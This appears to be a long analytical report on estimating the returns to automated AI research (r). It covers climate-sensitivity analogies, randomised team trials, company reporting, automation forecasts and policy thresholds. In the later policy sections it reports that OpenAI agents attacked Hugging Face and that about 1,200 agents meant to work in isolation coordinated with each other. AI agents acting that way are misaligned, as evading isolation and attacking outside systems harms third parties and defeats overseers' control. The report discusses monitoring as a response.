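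Leach (2007) studied how long it would take to learn climate sensitivity. Learning could take thousands of years when two parameters were unknown: how strongly temperature responds to carbon, and how much of one year's temperature carries over to the next. Analysts of AI software have similar trouble separating λ from β.

Kelly and Tan came closest to the procedure described here. They chose 50 possible true values of climate sensitivity, ran 150 simulations for each, and averaged the waiting times, weighting each by the prior probability of its true value. For "full learning", the planner had to reject values 5% above and 5% below the truth with 95% confidence, which took about 80 years on average. For "partial learning", the planner only had to reject values at least 1.5°C above the current best estimate, which took about 9 years at 99% confidence and 15 years at 99.9%.

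The choice of standard matters just as much for r. With permanent shocks of 0.5 and no persistent error, estimating r to within 5% by the standard of full learning would take about 235 years (original calculation). Partial learning is more like ruling out an r above 1.9. Telling whether r is above or below 1 is harder, because 1 lies near the middle of the prior. Kelly and Tan's planner was ruling out a tail with about 17% of the prior probability, while the prior for r puts 39% below 1.

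In Kelly and Tan's simulations, a planner could reject a high value and then find it plausible again after a year of unusual weather. Their main results therefore count only rejections that last, but counting the first rejection instead shortened the waits only slightly. The shortcut for r avoids the problem by checking each run on a fixed date. In a full simulation, counting every run that had ever passed 95% would overstate how many were still past it at the end.

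Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, concluded that by 2030 observations could show whether the climate sensitivity is 1.5°C or 3°C. Telling 3°C apart from 4.5°C would take until 2040, and telling 4.5°C apart from 6°C would take until 2065. The highest and most dangerous values take longest to distinguish because the ocean responds more slowly when sensitivity is high. These were "perfect model" experiments, in which the same equations generate the artificial data and fit them. A real analyst's equations are never exactly right, so such experiments tend to be optimistic about how soon the values can be distinguished. The six steps for r also describe a perfect-model experiment, unless the analyst fits the simulated data with a different model.

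In a newer perfect-model study, *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) argue that earlier ones left out too much uncertainty by treating only some of the parameters as unknown, which could have considerably distorted the learning rates. When they let all the parameters of their model vary, 30 years of simulated observations narrowed the range by 42% for a true sensitivity of 3°C. For a true sensitivity of about 5°C, the central estimate was still 16% off in 2100, and the fits overestimated both the heating effect of carbon dioxide and the strength of the feedback that offsets it.

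The shorter-term effect, called the "transient climate response", was much easier to learn. It is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Thirty years of data narrowed its range by 65% when the true sensitivity was 3°C, and by 2100 the central estimate was within 1.5% of the truth in every case. This is because the upper ocean adjusts in about 10 years and the deep ocean in about 200, so observations from this century mostly show the fast response.

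AI is the easier case on this point because, under the Jones law, software efficiency adjusts to a change in research input within months or a few years. Nobody would have to wait centuries to see the long-run response.

Noise is probably a greater obstacle for AI than for climate. Kelly and Tan set the typical weather shock at 0.11°C, and its effect fades while the warming signal grows as carbon dioxide accumulates. Shocks to software efficiency may be permanent, and so build up alongside the trend. We therefore can't estimate waiting times for AI just by shortening the climate ones to match the faster pace of software.

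In both fields, a second influence is hard to separate from the one of interest. Pollution particles called aerosols have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount and hidden part of the warming from carbon dioxide, much as growth in computing obscures the contribution of better algorithms. Bauer and colleagues expect cleaner air to make climate sensitivity easier to estimate, and a slowdown in computing could likewise make the returns to AI software research easier to estimate. A slowdown in carbon dioxide emissions would make climate sensitivity harder to estimate, because it weakens the warming signal. Kelly and Kolstad proved that stricter climate policy slows learning, although Kelly and Tan found that the effect is small.

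The history of climate research is less encouraging than most of the simulations. Bauer and colleagues note that the "likely" range for climate sensitivity had not narrowed significantly since 1979, despite more than four decades of additional observations and better models. They blame the short record of strong warming and the uncertain effect of aerosols.

Climate researchers can expect a doubling of carbon dioxide to follow the same physics in 2050 as it does today, although Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that feedbacks vary with the pattern of warming. For AI, the data come from research that people direct while computing grows, but the question is about research that AI systems do on a fixed stock of computing. Forethought therefore adjusted the estimate of r several times, by factors of up to two. New data would improve the initial estimate, but errors in the adjustments would remain,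 and the 0.3 used in the table doesn't include them.

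## Experiments and company records as quicker sources

An experimenter could change AI companies' research input on purpose, while analysts who wait for new data depend on the companies happening to change it in an informative way. Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and from statistical analysis of existing records, and that experiments would now teach them more.

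One of their proposals is to separate the effects of better training data and better algorithms. A new model usually has both, so analysts can't tell from published results which made it better. An experimenter could train an old and a new algorithm each on an old and a new data set, using the same amount of computing power each time. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill might think a software-driven acceleration less likely. They add that AI systems could also improve data, for example by filtering it or building training tasks.

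Researchers also want to know whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If so, they can experiment with less computing power, and a shortage of it matters less. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor x, which is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest. In their model, a constant x, however large, doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, because the experiments must still grow in step with the largest runs. Only a rising x would make a difference, so experimenters would have to repeat the test over several generations of models.

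The proposal that comes closest to measuring r is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much software innovation they achieve. Random assignment would keep a team's progress from influencing its budget, an influence that may bias the chess data.

### A trial with 180 teams

Suppose that half the teams in a trial get a base budget and the other half get ten times as much. All of them start from the same software and work for the same length of time, and each team's output is the growth in software efficiency that it achieves. Suppose also that the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1 among teams with the same budget, so a typical team is 2.7 times above or below the middle. (The sample sizes and errors here are original calculations.)

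With n teams in total, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 2/√n. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30, gives the error in the response to input:

standard error = 2 / (2.30 × √n)

For a standard error of 0.065, the trial would need about 180 teams. That number depends heavily on the ratio between the two budgets. If the larger budget were only twice the smaller one, the trial would need nearly 2,000 teams, and if it were a hundred times the smaller one, 45 would be enough.

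The response is λ if the budget covers both staff and computing, but smaller if it covers only computing. With a λ of 0.6 and a weight of two thirds on computing, for example, it would be 0.4. An experimenter could vary staff and computing separately by dividing the 180 teams into four equal groups. Each response would still have an error of 0.065. The trial would also show whether extra computing helps more when a team has more people, though the error on that comparison would be twice as large, at 0.13.

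The trial measures λ only in the short run. A team that suddenly gets ten times its usual budget may waste much of it. The trial also misses duplication between teams, which lowers λ for a whole field.

We also learn little about β from the trial, because every team starts from the same software and nobody works long enough to use up the easy improvements. Even if the trial showed that λ was exactly 0.6, r could be anywhere from 0.15 to 2.7, given the range of β that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision.

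An experimenter could measure β by giving teams different starting points. Some teams would begin with software ten times as efficient as the others', and under the Jones law their output would be lower by a factor of 10^β. If 180 teams were divided by both budget and starting point, λ and β would each have a standard error of 0.065. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, the log standard error of r would be 0.17, about half the smallest error among present estimates. But people who start from old software already know many of the improvements that came next, so they would progress more easily than if they had to discover them. This would make the estimate of β too high and the estimate of r too low.

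Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes as much computing as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. The Jones law may also be the wrong model. It sets no limit on how much research can go on in parallel, so a λ measured with budgets of 1 and 10 may not hold when automation multiplies research labour by thousands.

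One commenter on their article doubted that existing machine-learning research lacked the data they wanted, and preferred studying the real tasks that AI systems would have to take over. The commenter listed several barriers, including learning from few examples, generalising to new situations and continuing to learn after training. Research on those barriers would help forecast when automation will arrive and which tasks might delay it. But it would not show how quickly improvements become harder to find after automation arrives, so it can't replace an estimate of r.

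### Using AI systems as the researchers

Human researchers make such a trial expensive. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, prices human work at $119 an hour. At that rate, 180 people working 480 hours each over three months would cost about $10 million in salaries alone.

AI labour is much cheaper than human labour. In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents spent four days on research into post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run. The campaign cost about $11,800, and running the agents was only 9% of that. At that rate, 180 campaigns split evenly between budgets of $11,800 and $1,180 would cost about $1.2 million.

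The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning, so faster agents would barely have shortened the campaign. This is consistent with the concern that computing power limits research, although one project is weak evidence about a whole company.

AI agents also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, the agents' gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. They used further computing mostly for retries, debugging and similar experiments. A trial with such agents would give a low λ that reflects their present weaknesses. To predict automated AI research, analysts need the λ of agents that can do the whole job, which don't exist yet.

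### Contests that record effort

Public contests already provide some of the data that a trial would. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips (METR, 2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

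A contest with that many records reduces random error quickly. If improvements arrive at random and their sizes follow an exponential distribution, the relative error in the average growth rate is √(2/77), or about 16% (original calculation). The contest reached this precision in less than two years, whereas it took eleven years of chess data to estimate r about as precisely. The true error is probably larger, because a few records were unusually big jumps.

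The contest's history is weakest as a measure of research input. METR notes that it leaves out failed attempts and that much of the gain came from outside the contest. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6-fold, or about a seventh of the progress in logarithmic terms. An analyst who counted only the contestants' hours would credit them with the work of many other researchers and would probably overestimate r.

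The contest may also be a poor guide to frontier models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the falling cost of these training runs to measure algorithmic progress, while most estimates come from analysing papers. METR cites two analyses that compare the speedrun with the original 2019 training run, and both find that computing efficiency rose about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, compared with Ho and Whitfill's figure of 3-fold for language models. With the same research input, the contest's rate would give an r less than half as large.

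A later METR study, *Expenditure horizon* (2026), compares what people and agents achieve in this contest for a given amount of money. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, the whole 31-fold gain would have cost about $860,000, but METR estimates the total human effort at only about $250,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Both figures could be right if the total covers only part of the contest, or if early improvements were much cheaper than later ones, as they would be with a positive β. Dated records of hours and computing, including failed attempts, would let analysts estimate β from the rise in cost.

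The agents in METR's study found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. The Decoder notes that METR tested models only up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result may already be out of date. *TasteVal* covers models up to Opus 5.5 and records efficiency gains against total spending, with computing priced at the same rate for people and AI systems. If evaluators repeated a test like this with each new generation of models, they could see whether the amount of spending at which gains level off changes.

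### Whether computing can replace researchers

AI companies have much better records of effort than any contest, but outsiders see little of them. Whitfill and Wu's study shows how much that matters. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, labour can make up for missing computing, and the simple threshold of r = 1 applies. If it is exactly 1, r has to be scaled down by labour's weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's r/3 example. If it is below 1, computing limits progress so much that acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that past progress makes further progress easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human research would then accelerate without any automation.

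One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to compare computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. Computing became much cheaper over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The study's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

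The second estimate assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Under this assumption, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

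The second result is hard to interpret because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and the estimate depends only on whether headcount fell as wages rose relative to the price of computing, after allowing for the size of training runs. The headcount figures also include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because their assumption treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

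A company could replace that assumption with its own records of research computing, research staff and the size of each experiment, which would show whether researchers run larger experiments as the largest models grow. These records would not fully remove the effect of companies choosing staff and computing together, so a randomised trial would still be useful.

### What companies could publish

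*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the quantities that would help most. It divides research input into human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research, and weights the growth of each by its share of spending, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI.

| Quantity | Existing estimates | What companies could publish |
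|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Computing used to train each model since 2024 |
| Growth of research staff | 2-fold to 3-fold a year, mostly from total headcount | Researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
| Growth of computing for experiments | About 3.3-fold a year, from the total stock of AI chips | Spending on experiments by area and over time |
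| Growth of computing for AI researchers | None | Spending over time |
| Total research spending | Estimates for several companies, but no series over time | Yearly totals with a suitable price index |

For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research input both triple every year, so r is 1. If efficiency instead grew 10-fold a year with the same growth in research input, r would be 2.1. They also cite a 2.5-fold rate for the main training stage at frontier scale, which would lower r to 0.83 (original arithmetic).

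They then estimate how much capability rises as algorithms improve. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index, and they assume that software efficiency has the same effect. With an r of 1, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. They have almost no evidence on how much each point actually raises research effort, though a rough check suggests that present feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

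Filling the empty row in the table could change r substantially. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If computing for AI researchers grew at that rate, it would add 9.2 times its share of spending to the annual logarithmic growth of research inputs. If the other inputs and software efficiency still tripled every year, a 1% share would reduce r from 1 to 0.93, and a 10% share would reduce it to 0.58 (original calculation). The steady-growth formula fits such a sudden change poorly, but the example shows that r depends heavily on this share of spending, which is unpublished.

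Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies randomly assign labour and computing to research teams. Using AI labour would be cheaper, and it would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. In an invented example, if doubling each alone gave 10% more progress and doubling both gave 60%, labour and computing would be strong complements. If they could partly replace each other in the standard way, so that their effects multiplied, doubling both would give about 21%. Surveying more managers would average out their individual errors, but not the errors they share.

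*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, mostly for tracking how much research AI systems do and how well people oversee it. Four would help estimate r: gains in computing efficiency, the number of researchers, the division of computing between activities, and computing's share of research spending. The paper rates the last three as relatively straightforward for companies to track. It recommends that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals.

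Chan, Winter and colleagues go further and ask policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. They note that estimating r requires dividing spending into the same three categories that Cunningham and colleagues use. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI systems used inside companies or don't specify which figures to report.

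Industry totals would reduce the persistent error that comes from treating one company as the whole field, although they would still leave out universities. They would also hide differences between companies. Analysts could use those differences to reduce random error if they had separate records for each company, but the gain would be limited because companies copy each other's discoveries and many of the same shocks affect them all. With five companies and a correlation of 0.5 between their yearly shocks, one year of separate records from all five would reduce random error only about as much as 1.7 years of records from one company.

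Company records would help most by reducing persistent error, and companies could release figures for past years immediately. With a persistent error of 0.3 in r and permanent shocks of 0.5, no amount of data would let analysts distinguish an r of 1.9 from 1. If company records halved that error to 0.15, about 7 years of data would be enough, including the years already on record.

Adding the trial that varies both budgets and starting points would lower the smallest detectable r from 1.9 to about 1.7, assuming a persistent error of 0.3 in applying the trial's results to frontier research by AI systems. With that error, even an unlimited number of teams would lower the smallest detectable r only to about 1.66 (original calculations).

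## Forecasts of automated AI research set against the years needed

A better estimate of r would be most useful before AI systems take over all the research at an AI developer, because from then on r determines whether progress accelerates or fades. Published forecasts of that event and similar ones range from early 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

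### What each forecast predicts

*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that OpenAI planned to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims that it has built the intern, by its own measurements, and is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher could set its own research questions. It would still work under human supervision, so building it would not amount to AI systems doing all the research. OpenAI gives no probability of meeting the March 2028 date.

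The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives median dates, by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, which takes over the programming but not the rest of the research. In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give an earlier date for a harder milestone, writing that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

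Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic's pace of progress, published on 5 November 2026. The group's simple extrapolations now put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to runs that match the reported acceleration, gives a median of February 2027.

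Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024, and tentatively suggest that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects terms that help separate these milestones, including three from Ajeya Cotra of METR. She uses "adequacy" for the point when a field can barely keep going without people, "parity" for when removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing the people, and "supremacy" for when removing the people would speed it up. Clark's event is close to adequacy, and the superhuman researcher is close to parity. A company has little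 reason to remove people from research until supremacy, so fully automated research could come later than either milestone.

The latest date is 2050, the median expert's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI research is only one of those. The institute surveyed its experts months before METR's report.

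The report did not persuade the blogger thezvi that 2027 is the most likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### How much narrower the estimate could be by then

Suppose that an estimate of r comes from ten years of data and has a log standard error of 0.33, about the same as the best current estimates, and that all of the error is random. The table shows how much of the error would remain after more years of the same kind of data, and the smallest r above 1 that an analyst could then distinguish from 1 with 80% power (original calculations). The error falls in proportion to 1/√T if shocks are permanent, and eventually in proportion to 1/T^1.5 if they revert, where T is the number of years of data.

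| Years added | Forecast near that date | Error left, permanent shocks | Error left, reverting shocks | Smallest detectable r, permanent | Smallest detectable r, reverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 95% | 87% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | AI able to build its successor (Clark, 60%) | 91% | 76% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Automated coder (later of the April medians) | 85% | 60% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
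| 24 | General AI (median expert) | 54% | 16% | 1.7 | 1.2 |

To detect an r of 1.9, the error would have to fall to 69% of its present size, which would take about 3 more years of data with reverting shocks and about 11 with permanent shocks. For an r of 1.5, the error would have to fall to 44%, which would take about 7 years with reverting shocks and 42 with permanent ones. For an r of 1.2, it would have to fall to 20%, which would take about 20 years with reverting shocks and 247 with permanent ones.

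If AI research is automated by the end of 2028, the existing kind of data will not settle the question by then, even if r is 1.9. If it is automated in 2030, the data might settle the question for an r of 1.9, provided that shocks revert. If r is 1.2, the data could settle the question only if shocks revert and automation does not happen until close to 2050.

Extra years help a shorter record more. Two more years would cut the random error of a three-year record to 77% of its current size if shocks are permanent, or to 46% by the T^1.5 rule, although that rule is too optimistic for such a short record. All these figures leave out persistent error, which extra years of the same series don't reduce.

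### AI labour that staff counts miss

These calculations assume that the next few years of data will resemble the last ten, but the new data probably won't, because AI systems already do part of the research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. At OpenAI, until June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for each day of human work.

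A headcount omits this labour, so an analyst who measures input by staff will credit its results to unusually high returns. The OpenAI series, for example, gives an r of 0.96. If AI labour then doubled the growth rate of software efficiency while recorded staff and computing grew as before, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 1.9, even with the true returns unchanged.

Counting the hours that agents run doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how much researcher time an agent hour equals. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's research labour would be 4.1 times what its staff alone supply if a day of agent time equalled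 a full day of a researcher's time, but 1.3 times if it equalled a tenth of a day.

Researchers have tried to measure the worth of AI labour in several ways, with very different results:

- In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.4-fold to 2-fold and their speed 3-fold.
- Anthropic employees using its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures came from informal polls on Slack.
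- Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.
- In a trial with open-source developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had also taken part in an earlier study, and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result excludes zero.

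The trial doesn't rely on self-reports, but the developers and tasks that stand to gain most from AI may have dropped out of it, so the true speed-up could be much higher. METR considers the self-reports from the Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little effort. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing.

### Why a sudden rise in input could still help

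The same surge in AI labour could make r much easier to estimate if companies recorded it properly. Suppose that research input rises by a total of D in logarithmic terms over T years, and that software efficiency has time to adjust. The Jones law then predicts that ln A rises by r × D. Permanent shocks add noise with a standard deviation of s√T, so:

standard error of r = s√T / D

In steady growth, D is the growth rate of input times the number of years. If input grows twice as fast, D doubles while the noise stays the same, so each year of data is as informative as four years at the original rate. For example, a 100-fold rise in effective input over two years (D = 4.6) would be as informative as about 12 years of growth at 0.92 a year. If the variance of the shocks rises in proportion to the pace of progress, as in the noise model for chess, those two years would be only as informative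 as about five (original calculations).

A surge also helps separate λ from β, which steady growth cannot do, because growth first jumps by a factor that depends on λ and then falls back at a speed that depends on β.

All of this requires knowing how large the surge was. Even with no shocks, analysts would have to know the size of a 100-fold rise to within about 35% to distinguish an r of 1.2 from 1. To distinguish an r of 1.9 from 1, they would have to know it only to within a factor of 2.9. Estimates of how much AI adds to a person's work range from almost nothing to 12-fold.

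Because of this uncertainty, even Anthropic's recent acceleration leaves λ uncertain by a factor of eleven. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's report that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure combines the effects of software and training computing, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. If the average figures from the joined benchmarks apply to Anthropic, software progress alone must therefore have sped up about 2.3-fold. Assuming a rise in research labour caused this, λ would be 3.6 if AI doubled that labour and labour has a weight of one third in research input, or 0.33 if AI multiplied labour by 12 and labour is the only input that matters (original calculation).

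To benefit from the next surge, companies would need dated records of the computing used to run AI researchers, kept separate from the computing used for experiments, and regular tests of what that AI labour is worth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials that measure how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could randomly assign teams an older or a newer model, and people might be more willing to take part than in a trial that asks them to work without AI.

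Safety pauses could provide the kind of evidence that the chess data lacked, because they change research input for reasons unrelated to how well research is going. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it placed new security restrictions on its Astra model. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the decline.

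Even if a two-week pause had stopped all software progress, it would have reduced the growth in ln A by about 0.04, while ordinary shocks with an s of 0.5 typically move ln A by 0.1 in that time. A complete six-month halt would reduce the growth by 0.55, compared with typical shocks of 0.35, so a single pause of that length would still give only modest evidence.

### Watching for the acceleration itself

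An analyst could watch for the acceleration that r is supposed to predict instead of estimating r. Anthropic has a criterion of this kind, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

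Anthropic wrote in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

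METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4.

Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is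 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The twofold criterion therefore has much the same difficulty as r, in that the best estimate is close to the threshold and the range covers both sides of it.

Even an undisputed doubling of the pace of software progress would not show whether progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing. Suppose a one-off rise in research input doubles the pace, and input then grows as before. With a β of 1 and initial growth of 1.1 a year, the Jones law implies that progress a year later is only 1.2 times as fast as normal. With a β of 0.224, it is still 1.6 times as fast (original calculation). A lasting speed-up is better evidence of feedback than a brief one, but it could also mean that easy improvements are running out slowly.

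Anthropic's acceleration has lasted about a year. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but cannot explain why it has continued. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd doubted that a feedback loop had begun and considered whether there was a simpler explanation, that Anthropic's new model was just about five times larger than the last. METR had access to training records that Todd did not.

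Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration more directly, by checking whether each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by the required 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. The researchers assume that AI made little difference to engineers' productivity then, and use a later staff survey that reported a 4-fold gain. Spread over 16 points, that compounds to about 9% per point, short of the 15%. The 4-fold figure is probably too high, in which case the true feedback is even weaker.

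However, this test still requires an estimate of r, because the required gain is inversely proportional to r. The 15% figure assumes an r of 1. An r of 1.9 would lower it to about 8%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The break-even value of r is about 1.8 (original calculation).

Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, which an average over 16 points would not show. In October, Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain with its best internal model as they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those models are less than about five points apart and the polls reflect real research effort, the latest gain would exceed 15% a point. Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

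### How much warning acceleration would give

In Chan and colleagues' example of full automation, the pace of progress doubles after about 9 months and reaches ten times its starting level after 17. Someone who recognised the doubling immediately would have under 8 months before the tenfold increase. In the version where the tenfold increase takes 44 months, the pace doubles after 24, leaving about 20 (original calculations).

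An acceleration is unlikely to be recognized immediately. Anthropic's dates from around October 2025, and METR's assessment of it appeared 13 months later. In the faster case, a delay that long would leave no warning time. Ho and colleagues' method for finding breaks in the benchmark trend is much quicker, but it produces so many false alarms that it would be hard to justify drastic action based on it.

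An outsider who sees only released models will also notice each acceleration later than the company does. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

Forecasters gave little warning of this speed-up. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold that year. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

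METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Measuring before each release how much research effort the new model adds would give earlier warning than waiting for the overall pace to change, because the company could see the feedback strengthening from one model to the next.

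### Which decisions depend on r

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures before the evidence is clear and activate them as it emerges, because progress could outpace normal policymaking and some safeguards take years to establish. By this reasoning, governments can reasonably wait for a better estimate of r before activating some measures, but they should not delay preparing them.

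A measure that prevents a large loss if r is above 1, and does nothing otherwise, is worth adopting when the chance that r is above 1 exceeds the measure's cost as a share of that loss. With the prior matched to Forethought's range, that chance starts at 61%, so a measure costing 5% of the loss and one costing half of it are both worth adopting. Two more years of data, with permanent shocks of 0.5 and a persistent error of 0.3, would reverse the decision in about 7% of cases for the first measure and about 36% for the second (original calculations). Better estimates of r are therefore worth more when the precaution is expensive, but waiting for them leaves everyone unprotected if automation arrives first.

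Many of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend, such as company reporting, outside audits and emergency plans, are inexpensive by this standard. Several would be useful whatever r turned out to be. The Hugging Face attack, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other, happened while people still directed the research. Governments don't need to know the returns to research before requiring companies to monitor agents or protect their models from theft.

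An r below 1 would not guarantee slow progress either, because automation could still bring a large and possibly sudden improvement that society would have to absorb. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands whom leading companies employ. If automation multiplied research labour by 1,000, r were 0.8 and labour were the only input that mattered, software efficiency would eventually rise to 1,000^0.8, or about 250, times its previous path, even without further feedback. That is about five years of progress at 1.1 a year. If labour had a weight of one third, the gain would be about 6-fold, or under two years of progress (original calculations).

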